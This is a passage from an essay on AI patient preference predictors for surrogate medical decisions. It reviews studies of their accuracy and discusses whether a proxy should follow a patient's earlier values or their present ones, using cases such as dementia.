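Bioethics Today's *Ethical Complexities in Utilizing Artificial Intelligence for Surrogate Decision Making* raises a more troubling objection. It suggests that if the P4 worked, families and doctors might have a moral or even legal duty to follow it, which could stop them from considering the patient's present best interests. Earp and colleagues would make its use optional and keep humans responsible for the decision. That protects the family's formal authority, but a daughter who wanted antibiotics for Rupina would find it harder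 to argue for them if a very accurate P4 predicted that her mother would have refused.

### What the tests have measured

Starke, Jox and others built the first working predictor of this kind, using a different machine-learning method. The Technical University of Munich's *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025) describes how they used survey data from 1,811 people in Switzerland to predict whether each would want resuscitation if their heart and breathing stopped. One model used demographic facts, another used data likely to be in health records, and a third added more information about individual preferences. All three were more accurate than the participants' partners, with accuracy of up to 70.6%.

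That accuracy is less impressive if the participants mostly agreed with one another. If 70% of them wanted resuscitation, a program that always predicted "yes" would have been right almost as often. The comparison with partners is more useful, since a partner is often the person doctors would ask.

*Words to Describe What I'm Feeling* (Sim, Quek and colleagues, 2025) tested an AI proxy that people could train on their own preferences. Fifteen volunteers in Singapore, all at least 40 years old, told a system running on GPT-4o about their preferences. It then made resuscitation decisions for them in five imagined situations, ranging from a treatable infection to the last weeks of life with relatives in conflict. The volunteers and the system agreed 86.7% of the time. This figure isn't directly comparable with the evidence the paper cites that human proxies misrepresent patients' wishes in about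 a third of cases, because the volunteers had just told the system what they wanted and the study was very small.

Neither test involved patients who had lost capacity, and Earp and colleagues explain why such a test would be difficult. Researchers can't ask these patients what they want, and those who die can't confirm the prediction afterward. Those who recover may have changed their minds, and in some cases may arguably not be the same person. Earp and colleagues therefore recommend testing predictors on competent people who imagine being ill, and where possible on people close to losing capacity. According to *Patient preference predictors revisited*, no hospital or clinic had adopted a predictor 18 years after the first proposal.

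These tests also don't match the P4's purpose. The philosopher Ben Schwan asked whether it should predict the choice a patient would actually make or the one that best fits their values. Earp and colleagues choose the second, arguing that doctors shouldn't withhold intravenous medicine from an unconscious patient just because a morbid fear of needles would have made him refuse it. That seems right, but it makes the P4 more like an ideal advisor than a predictor. If the P4 recommends the medicine and the patient would have refused it, a test of stated choices counts this as an error. Developers would need another way to distinguish a fear the patient would want them to ignore from a conviction they must respect.

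### Which self the proxy represents

*Paediatric Preference Prediction* separates two parts of substituted judgment, the factual question of what the patient would decide in the present circumstances if they had the capacity, and the moral claim that surrogates should act on the answer. For S, who is unconscious, the factual question is fairly clear. For Rupina, it could mean two things. We could imagine the earlier Rupina, with all her old values, looking at her present life, or the present Rupina, with her present pleasures and attachments, suddenly able to reason about them. The first might refuse the antibiotics, and the second would probably take them.

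A P4 trained on Rupina's old emails would answer as the earlier Rupina would have. Its developers would have sided with Dworkin, perhaps without realizing it. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* similarly notes that a model may predict what patients now think about a future illness, but not what they will want when they have it. It cites a review in which about 30% of patients changed their preferences unpredictably.

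Adding recent information, such as her nurses' notes about how much she enjoys the garden, wouldn't settle which Rupina's preferences should count. Earp and colleagues explain that developers can make some material count for more by training the model on it more times. For Rupina, that setting would help determine how much each self's preferences count, much as Pettigrew's weights do, but nobody reading the prediction would see it. It would be better for a proxy to report separately what the earlier Rupina would have chosen and what the present one seems to want.

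Developers could let people correct the proxy before they lose capacity. Earp and colleagues welcome a suggestion to have the P4 draft an advance directive for the person to edit and approve. The National University of Singapore's *P4 (Personalised Patient Preference Predictor)* describes a version under development as a "patient co-pilot." It learns a person's priorities from imagined situations, shows which values led to each recommendation, and points out inconsistencies. This brings the proxy closer to Lang's advisor and should catch many mistakes. But the person who approves the draft is still the earlier self. A designer could at least ask her directly how much her later contentment should count if she turns out to enjoy a life she now dreads.

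Suppose that Fred has used Lang's advisor for thirty years and then develops dementia. He had always told it that he would refuse treatment in this condition, but now he smiles at visitors and asks for more pudding. Co-reasoning would require him to explain such a large change, and he can't. If the advisor applied its usual rule and left its models unchanged until he did, it would permanently follow his earlier preferences because of his disability, not because anyone had decided that they should prevail. Its designers would therefore need a separate rule for when he can no longer argue with it.

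Some of the fifteen volunteers in Sim and colleagues' study wanted a human to approve the proxy's decisions. That human might notice that Fred was enjoying himself. But six of the volunteers couldn't name anyone they trusted to decide for them, so for people like them the human might be a stranger who had only the proxy's account of who they used to be.
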